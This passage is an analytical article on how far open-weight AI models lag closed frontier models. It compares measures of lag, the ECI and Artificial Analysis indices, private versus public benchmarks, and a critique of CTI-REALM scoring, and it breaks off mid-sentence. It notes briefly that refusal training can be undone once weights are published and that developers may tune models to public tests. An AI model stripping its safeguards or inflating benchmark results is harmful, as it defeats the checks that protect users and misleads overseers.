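# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, where the gap is heading, and what it means for power

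## What it means for open models to lag

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. The strongest models have nearly always had unpublished weights, and models with published weights have matched them some months later.

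Estimates made during 2026 put open-weight models about two to ten months behind the frontier, depending on the tests used and how the lag is measured. The length of the lag affects how long the leading AI companies can charge a premium for their best work, and how much time a hospital or a bank has to prepare before a model that is good at breaking into computers becomes free to download. The estimates disagree partly because people use the word "gap" for several quantities that do not rise and fall together.

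### Open weights and closed models

An *open-weight model* is a model whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through a service run by its developer or a host the developer has licensed. The *frontier* is the best capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date, excluding models that companies have trained but not yet released.

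Open-weight releases provide less than open source requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the recipe for its training data, which the standard definition of open source AI requires. Users can run and alter such a model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

Licences also differ. Amazon lets developers use its Ergo model in commercial products for free, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The Beijing company Moonshot AI attaches more conditions to its Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a firm must sign a separate agreement if it offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year.

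The need for hardware is also a restriction. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even then it is too large for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* points out. Many users of the largest open-weight models will therefore rent them from a cloud company, much as they would rent a closed model, but any company that meets the licence terms can host an open-weight one.

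### Why no one can take a release back

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it. It can also add filters, ban users, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. All of this depends on controlling access to the machines that run the model.

Publishing the weights ends that control permanently. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People download the weights, share them and run them on private systems that no one monitors. Each copy works as well as the original without any connection to the developer, so taking down the official download page doesn't disable the copies people already have. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because someone with the weights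 can often undo that training easily.

Before releasing a model, developers must therefore take any precautions they want to rely on. Moonshot AI, for instance, removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, Metro Libre reports.

The permanence of open weights is partly a benefit for users. AISI lists among their advantages a dependable base that no provider can change or discontinue. Closed models lack this assurance. Anthropic's current top model, Claude Fable 5.2, is guaranteed to remain available only until 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

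### Who publishes weights

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai publishes the GLM models, DeepSeek the V series and Alibaba many of its Qwen models, and the phone maker Xiaomi has joined them. In the West, Meta had kept its Muse Spark model closed since April 2026 before releasing an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* attributes the change to China's growing influence in the field. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with models including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, published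 two smaller open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. Alibaba kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed, so the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between China and the United States.

### Three quantities

Suppose every model has a score on a single scale. Let C(t) be the best score any closed model has reached by date t, and O(t) the best score any open-weight model has reached by then.

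- The **score gap** is C(t) − O(t), in points.
- The **lag** is t − s, where s is the first date on which C(s) ≥ O(t). It is the time since closed models first reached the level that the best open-weight model has now.
- The **catch-up time** is u − t, where u is the first date on which O(u) ≥ C(t). It is the time that open-weight models will need to reach the level the frontier has now.

We can calculate the score gap and the lag from past scores, but we can only forecast the catch-up time until the open-weight model catches up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap, and notes that people usually mean the backward-looking one when they say "the gap".

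An invented series of releases shows how differently the three can behave. Each row gives the position on the day of the release.

| Month | Release and its score | C(t) | O(t) | Score gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed 1: 100 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | Closed 2: 110 | 110 | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | Open 1: 100 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
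| 9 | Closed 3: 120 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| 12 | Open 2: 110 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 14 | Closed 4: 140 | 140 | 110 | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| 15 | Open 3: 120 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | Closed 5: 150 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 11 | unknown |
| 24 | Open 4: 140 | 150 | 140 | 10 | 10 | unknown |

Between month 12 and month 15, the score gap doubled from 10 points to 20. The lag fell from nine months to six, because Open 3 matches a closed model that is only six months old. The catch-up time tripled from three months to nine, because Closed 4 was a large jump that open-weight developers will take a long time to equal. A commentator in month 15 could therefore correctly report either that open models are closing in or that they are falling further behind, depending on the measure used.

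Lag and catch-up time are equal when both scores rise smoothly and the open curve is the closed curve moved d months later, so that O(t) = C(t − d). Closed models then reached today's open level d months ago, and open-weight models will reach today's closed level d months from now. Both times remain d whatever the curve's shape, although the score gap stays constant if the curve is a straight line and widens if progress speeds up. Once the delay starts to change, lag and catch-up time differ, because today's catch-up time depends on how long the delay will be when open-weight models reach today's closed level. Using today's lag to predict catch-up time therefore assumes that the delay will stay the same.

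The size of a score gap depends on the scale as well as the formula. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points, 65 to 47, on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a gap of 31 points between the same models in early December, 368 to 337, on the company's Progress Index, which it built for comparisons over time. Each score gap is meaningful only on its own scale, whereas the lag is always measured in months, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparisons.

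A lag still depends on the test used to measure it. In the results Amazon published, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of every closed model listed, the best of which is Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. The score gap is therefore negative, and the lag is undefined because none of the closed models compared has yet reached Kimi's score. On Terminal-Bench Science, a science benchmark in the same set, Fable 5.2 scores 70.2 and Kimi 35.7. Any single figure for the lag averages over differences this large.

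### The lag grows between releases

The lag of open-weight models grows by a day each day until a better one is released. Raschka found that when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched an index score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released in the 29 days since. The lag of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on that index, grew from 175 to 177 days in the two days after its release.

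The lag therefore grows by one day each day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Measuring it only on release days captures only its low points. In the invented series, the lag averages 7.75 months across the four open release days, but 10 months across every day from month 6 to month 24.

The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers through its own service on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Using the earlier date gives a lag of 52 days instead of 64. The date the weights were published is the right one for determining when the capability passed out of the developer's control.

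### Matching models whose scores do not match

Unlike the open-weight models in the invented series, real ones almost never exactly match an earlier closed model's score. Closed models also advance in jumps, so an analyst has to decide which past date to measure the lag from. scaling01 sets out the options and applies them to Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

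- Counting from the nearest closed model *above* Kimi K3, GPT-5.4 Pro, gives a lag of 4.4 months. This tends to be too short, because the developer of the better closed model had presumably passed Kimi K3's level at some point before the release.
- Counting from the nearest closed model *below*, GPT-5.3-Codex, gives 5.3 months. This tends to be too long, since that model had not quite reached Kimi K3's level.
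- Fitting a trend line to each group of models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months.

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The price is that the result depends on the kind of line, and that a line smooths over any real break in the trend. If Kimi K3 marked the start of faster progress, the fitted figure would hide it. The formula for the lag given above takes the nearest closed model at or above the open one's score, as do Raschka and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which is one reason why their figures come out on the short side.

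The same exercise shows how far a catch-up time can exceed a lag. The trend line for Chinese models does not reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027. scaling01 puts the catch-up time at eleven months from that launch, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen. A forecast of this kind should state its starting date, because the wait is under eight months if counted from Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3 in mid-July.

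Because the scores are uncertain, measuring the lag also requires a rule for when an open-weight model counts as having caught up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of re-estimates of both scores. Under that lenient rule, the lag averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. If the open-weight model's central estimate had to be higher, the same data would give six months. Epoch AI also measures the lag from a different starting date, the last one on which the best closed model was not yet clearly better. In month 6 of the invented series, this would give a lag of three months, while the formula above gives six.

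### What the number measures

If a capability first appears in a closed model in January and in an open-weight model in July, anyone who wants it in the six months between needs a company's permission. The company can set the price, watch for misuse, turn customers away or withdraw the model. From July on, a refusal no longer keeps the capability from anyone who can run the open-weight model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is a current example of a model with restricted access. According to TecAdmin, it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic supplies it mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes.

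Those six months are a catch-up time when counted forward from January and a lag when counted back from July. A rival closed developer may catch up sooner, so the first developer doesn't necessarily have a monopoly for the whole period. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for example, all released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November 2026. Customers can then choose between closed developers, but they still depend on one of them for access. The period of control may also have begun earlier than the public record shows, since Raschka cautions that developers may have reached the same scores privately before they released anything. AISI treats the interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before the same capability becomes available without the same safeguards.

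## Combined benchmark scores since 2023

Measuring how far open-weight models trailed the frontier from 2023 to 2026 requires a scale that combines many tests, because no single benchmark works for the whole period. Today's best models score close to 100 per cent on many of the tests in use when OpenAI released GPT-4, and models from that time score close to zero on many of the newest tests. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis build their combined scales in different ways, and the choice of scale can change a model's measured lag by months.

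### How the ECI joins different tests

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the difficulty of the exams and the ability of the pupils at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the ECI applies this to AI. Each model has one number, its capability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and a slope. Together they predict the model's score on the benchmark:

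expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 per cent. A steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a short range. Moving from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

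Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using scores from 41 benchmarks. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through a third model that shares some benchmarks with each. The calculation uses only benchmark scores and ignores release dates, developers and compute, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better or that open-weight models are worse.

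The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would leave all the predictions unchanged. So would doubling every difference and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 157 means little except in comparison with other models' scores. In theory, a ten-point difference represents the same advance anywhere on the scale.

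Each score has a margin of error. Kimi K3, for example, scored 157.3 in data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. To limit this uncertainty, Epoch AI now scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the range in which results are most informative about capability.

Google DeepMind, which develops closed models, funded the paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's safety researchers worked on it. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI is an independent product, and its code is public.

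### Averages with chosen weights

The Intelligence Index has a simpler design. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25 per cent, and the company decides how to divide that share among the category's tests. In coding, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15 per cent of the total and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, according to figures Raschka collected. Its index score of 26.0 is the average of the four.

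Such an average gives every extra percentage point on a given test the same weight, while the ECI gives it more weight when the score is already high. With ARC-AGI's slope, raising the expected score from 50 to 55 per cent takes about one ECI point, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 3.6. The same test results can therefore put two models almost level on one index and clearly apart on the other.

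An average is also hard to use over long periods, because all the models have to be scored on the same tests. Five of the nine tests in version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index are missing from version 5.0.1, and the other four remain only as new versions or subsets. Raschka therefore measured the lag on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. The company's *AI Trends* describes that index as an item response theory estimate, which makes it similar to the ECI.

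The two differ mainly in their data. The Progress Index draws on Artificial Analysis's own set of evaluations. Epoch AI combines its own test runs with results from independent leaderboards and, for older benchmarks, scores that developers reported. Developers may report only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by including sources that publish every result.

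### What one score can show

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. An eight-point gap therefore represents 16 months of progress at the slower rate but about seven months at the faster one.

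A lead in points also translates roughly into the length of task a model can complete. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about twice the time horizon measured by the testing organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the relationship still holds, a model eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

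These scores measure reliability much less well. Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests three or five times and averages the results, so a model that solves the same seven tasks out of ten on every run gets about the same average score as one with a 70 per cent chance of solving each task. A firm could safely give the consistent model those seven tasks, but it would have to check everything the other model produced. Artificial Analysis's AA-AnalystAgent test gives credit only when a model succeeds on all five attempts, but it isn't part of the index.

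Combined scores are also a poor guide to work that the tests do not cover. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very good in its own field. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text, and its publisher warns that it may not apply to every use. Even on tested work, the lag can be longer than the general figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months on cybersecurity.

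### From a year behind to a few months

When Meta released Llama 2 70B in July 2023, it was still far behind GPT-4, trailing by almost 13 ECI points. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* nevertheless calls it the first open model to approach the frontier.

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Ben Cottier, who led the research, put the overall lag at about a year. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4, according to TIME.

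On Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024. The sixteen-month catch-up time is counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The two figures differ so much because the frontier hardly moved between those dates. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scores 128.8. Llama passed both at once with 129.0. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model for the next seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

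In October 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to estimate that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It reported the lag as "around 3 months". The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

Part of the drop from a year to about three months is due to the method. Epoch AI measured the delay at each ECI level and averaged across the levels, so a long period in which the frontier barely rose had little effect on the result. It also treated models as equal if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. Under this rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

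The next estimate, in May 2026, was a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI called this slightly larger than the gap it had found in October. This is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, because the new estimate covered five months instead of almost three years and averaged over days instead of ECI levels, and the four-month lag was well inside the earlier interval.

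By Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the frontier by 93 days and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, by 177 days, a difference of almost three months.

| Date of estimate | Source | Scale | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by Özcan and colleagues | Separate tasks | Delay in matching closed models on each task | 5 to 22 months |
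| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Average across ECI levels since January 2023; statistical ties count as caught up | 3.5 months; 7 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Daily average, January to May 2026; open model must be ahead in at least 5% of re-estimates | 4 months; 8 points |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Same period; open model's central estimate must be higher | 6 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | Time since a closed model first reached the same score, for the best open-weight model | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
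| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | Time since a closed model first reached the same score | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Ergo) |

### One release on two scales

Raschka also gives release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures fall from early 2025 onward, reaching 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the ECI doesn't show the same trend. The table below applies Raschka's rule to Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

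| Open-weight model | Release date in Epoch AI's data | ECI | First closed model at or above it | Lag on the ECI (days) | Lag on the Progress Index (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 34 | 130 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 204 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | – |
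| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 133 | 95 |

On the ECI, the lag was about a month for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, and between five and seven months for the next three models in the table. It had grown to almost eight months by the day before Kimi K3 came out, which cut it to a little over four. The Kimi K3 figure uses the date Moonshot AI announced the model, so using the date the weights were published could only make the lag longer.

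GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier than DeepSeek-V3 on the Intelligence Index, but the order is reversed on the ECI. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2. On the ECI, DeepSeek-V3 was about three and a half months behind and GLM-5.2 about seven.

Some of the disagreement comes from tiny differences in score. Llama 3.1 405B beats GPT-4o by less than 0.2 points on the ECI, so its lag is measured from the release of the next closed model up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Llama had scored 0.2 points less, its lag would have been measured from GPT-4o's release and would have been 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure. The 90 per cent interval for Llama's score is six points wide, far too wide to establish whether it outperforms GPT-4o.

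On the ECI, DeepSeek-R1 falls in the wide gap between o1-mini, at 136.6, and o1, at 142.7. Raschka counts the 130 days from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview. The ECI rates DeepSeek-R1 above both, so the lag on that index starts with the release of o1 three months later.

The range of lags across several releases is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one release. Release-day lags run from one to seven months on the ECI, and from two to six on the Progress Index if Ergo is included. On the ECI, the lag seems to have been shortest around DeepSeek-R1 and longer afterwards, rather than shrinking steadily since 2023. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. It reports larger gaps on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6).

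### Why eight points came out as four months

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate appears inconsistent. It puts the gap at 8 points and the lag at four months, but if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, 8 points should correspond to 6.9 months, or 6.4 months at 15 points a year. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

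Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up, which requires the open-weight model to score higher in only 5 per cent of recalculations, each based on a random resample of the benchmark scores. The score gap is the difference between the two central estimates, with no such allowance. Four months of progress at 14 points a year is only 4.7 points. In effect, an open-weight model could be about three points behind a closed one and still count as having caught up.

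For example, on 28 May 2026, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6 in the data published at the time. The best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35. The gap of 7.75 points corresponds to 6.6 months at 14 points a year. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which gives a similar lag of 6.3 months.

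GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6. If Kimi K2.6 still came out ahead in one recalculation out of twenty, the lag would start later, on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released a better model, GPT-5.3 Codex. The lag would then fall to 3.7 months, even though the central scores were unchanged.

Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's average rate of improvement can also mislead, because the frontier does not rise evenly. By September, new test results had revised the scores of existing models, widening the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 in Epoch AI's data from 7.75 points to 10.7. At 14 points a year, this would put the lag on 28 May at more than nine months. But Gemini 3 Pro is still the first closed model to score above Kimi K2.6, so the lag counted from release dates remains 6.3 months. The revised scores imply that the frontier rose about 20 points a year between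 Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, well above the long-term average.

Six months is the better central estimate of the lag in early 2026. The four-month figure is closer to a lower bound, because it counts from the latest date at which the data could not rule out a tie. Under this rule, the less precisely the tests measure an open-weight model, the more easily it counts as level with a better one. Comparing both models within the same recalculation removes some of this uncertainty, but not the part specific to each model.

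Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The ECI also leaves out closed models that lack enough public results, which can include companies' strongest unreleased models.

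## Private tests and changes of scoring

If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them, in which case its score partly measures memory. Some testers therefore keep their questions or answers private. In the most direct comparison, open-weight models are about four months further behind on private tests than on public ones. Changing how a test scores answers can also widen a gap or reverse it.

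### Seventeen benchmarks

The comparison comes from *How far behind are open models?*, posted on the forum LessWrong around spring 2026 by the people who run Håvard Tveit Ihle's machine-learning benchmark, WeirdML. The study estimates that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones, based on about 110 data points from eight private and nine public benchmarks.

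For each benchmark, the study sets score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model to reach a level and the first open-weight model to do so. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reached several levels 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, so the study records a lag of 4.3 months on the date of R1's release.

This method tends to give longer lags than the formula behind the ECI and Progress Index figures above. The formula uses only the highest level a new open-weight model has reached, while the study counts every level the model is the first open one to pass. Suppose Open 2 were missing from the invented series of releases. Open 3 would then be the first open model to pass both 110 and 120, in month 15. Closed models reached those levels in months 3 and 9, so the study would record lags of 12 and 6 months, an average of 9, while the formula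 would give 6.

One reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. The authors replied that the model was closer to the frontier than that, but that it had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. Their private figure is therefore not directly comparable with Raschka's lags, though it is comparable with their public figure, which they calculated in the same way.

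But the two groups also differ in what they test. The public benchmarks are mostly exam questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, with a few coding tests. The private ones include METR's long tasks, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath. Open-weight models might do worse on these even if every question were public. The same problem arose when the benchmarks were sorted by subject, because the lag was longest in reasoning and all three reasoning benchmarks were private.

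Some of the private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. When a closed model is tested on ARC-AGI, the questions pass through its developer's servers, whereas open-weight models run on other companies' machines. Four of the eight private benchmarks have such exposure. If closed models gained from it, they would reach each level too early and the measured lag would be too long. On the public tests, developers reported many of the older scores themselves, along with all the open-weight results that count on Humanity's Last Exam. If open-weight developers reported flattering scores, the public lag would be too short. The true difference in lag between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than four months.

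The study's finding that the lag was shortest around DeepSeek-R1's release is better supported, because it holds for both groups of benchmarks. The two groups share no tests, so leaked questions or one odd benchmark can't easily explain the pattern. The finding also fits the ECI figures.

### One model, several lags

The measured lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, depends heavily on the test. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb puts it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lag of only 2.2 months, the smallest recorded on that index.

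On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured 46 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5, according to a comment on *How far behind are open models?*. The commenter and the study's authors calculated that, under the study's method, a hypothetical score of about 40 per cent would put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind three closed models from November 2025 on the higher levels, and eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro on the lower ones.

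The authors left out CAISI's results because CAISI had not run the test under the same conditions as the other results. The official scores were about 69 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 85 for GPT-5.5, both some six points higher than CAISI's. But the authors said they had expected DeepSeek V4 to shorten the lag more than it had, and that scores like CAISI's could change their estimate. Few private tests regularly cover open-weight models, so leaving out one result can affect the estimate.

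METR's time horizons have the same problem. The commenter knew of no METR test of a Chinese model after Kimi K2 in November 2025. That model's time horizon was 15 minutes at an 80 per cent success rate and 58 minutes at 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure was about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released roughly eight months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking lags by about seven months on the ECI. The lag is also about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, which few developers are likely to train for. These results suggest that the lag on unfamiliar work is longer than the four to six months on public benchmarks, though not necessarily as long as ten.

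### The October 2026 index change

Artificial Analysis has been giving private tests more weight in its Intelligence Index to make it harder for developers to game. Version 4.2, in early September, doubled the share of private tests to 40 per cent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised it to 45 per cent, according to a company post in the archive of the newsletter The Code. On 27 October, the company announced that private datasets made up most of the index for the first time in version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

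Private tests count for about 60 per cent of the score under the weights published by Artificial Analysis. AA-Briefcase (long office projects), FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) and AA-Omniscience (knowledge) count for 15 per cent each, CritPt (physics) for 10 and AutomationBench-AA (office software) for 5. "Private" here includes tests on which only the answers are secret, such as CritPt.

Four days after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to customers, the index changed its tests and scoring, and the model reportedly went from 3 points behind the leading model to 12. The models had not changed overnight, so the new tests and scoring must account for nearly all of the difference. Kimi may have scored well on the old tests because the questions were in its training data, but the wider gap alone doesn't prove this.

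Earlier changes to the index make that conclusion doubtful. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled from 6 points to 12. The company did not present this change as a move to private tests. Private tests' share of the index then rose from 20 to 45 per cent between the summer and the autumn, with little effect on the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The summer scores in the table for both models come from Artificial Analysis, and the autumn scores come from its *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*.

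| Models compared | Index version | Private share | Closed model | Open-weight model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | – | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 4.1 (June) | 20% | 55 | 43 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 4.1 and 4.1.1 (summer) | 20% | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | 4.3.2 (autumn) | 45% | 51 | 44 | 7 |

The October change to version 5 also introduced two new benchmarks, upgraded three others and raised the weight of science from 20 to 25 per cent of the total. Most of that share comes from Terminal-Bench Science, a public test on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about half as much as Claude Fable 5.2 in Amazon's results. The test has a weight of 15 per cent, so that difference would account for about five of the 18 points between the two models in late November. Kimi's weakness in science, rather than the use of private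 questions, therefore explains a good part of the gap.

Strict scoring rules can also widen the measured gap between models. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. If one model has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each criterion and another has a 90 per cent chance, and the criteria are independent, the first completes 51 per cent of the tasks (0.95^13) and the second 25 per cent (0.90^13). A five-point difference in accuracy on each criterion therefore becomes a 26-point difference in score. FrontierCode 2.0 has a similar rule, under which a model that fails any essential check scores zero for the task.

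Such rules may well be right for a firm that can't use a report with even one wrong figure. But they change the gap in points between two models far more than the gap in months, because older closed models also lose points under them. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, so the jump from 3 points to 12 is poor evidence that the lag quadrupled.

### A benchmark that favoured open models

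Scoring can also make open-weight models look better than they are. CTI-REALM is a benchmark for defensive security work. A model reads a report on a hacking campaign, searches logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open-weight and seven closed models on 50 of the benchmark's tasks.

Open-weight models took the top two places under the benchmark's own scoring. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.74 out of 1 and Kimi K3 scored 0.72. The next three were xAI's Grok 4.6, a closed model, at 0.71, the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 0.70, and Claude Opus 5, also closed, at 0.69. The order is not firm, because GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.70 in another run under the same conditions, which would have put it third.

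Garg and colleagues then looked at how the benchmark awarded credit. In the stage where the model has to identify the attackers' techniques, it got credit for a correct technique anywhere in its output, including its reasoning, and lost nothing for wrong ones. Another stage was meant to check whether the model had run searches, and two different searches that returned results were enough to pass. GPT-5.6 Terra passed this check on only 52 per cent of the tasks because it ran few searches, even though on every task it had tested the detection query it finally submitted.

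The researchers replaced these scores with measures of the work each model actually handed in. The typical open-weight model lost its lead on both stages:

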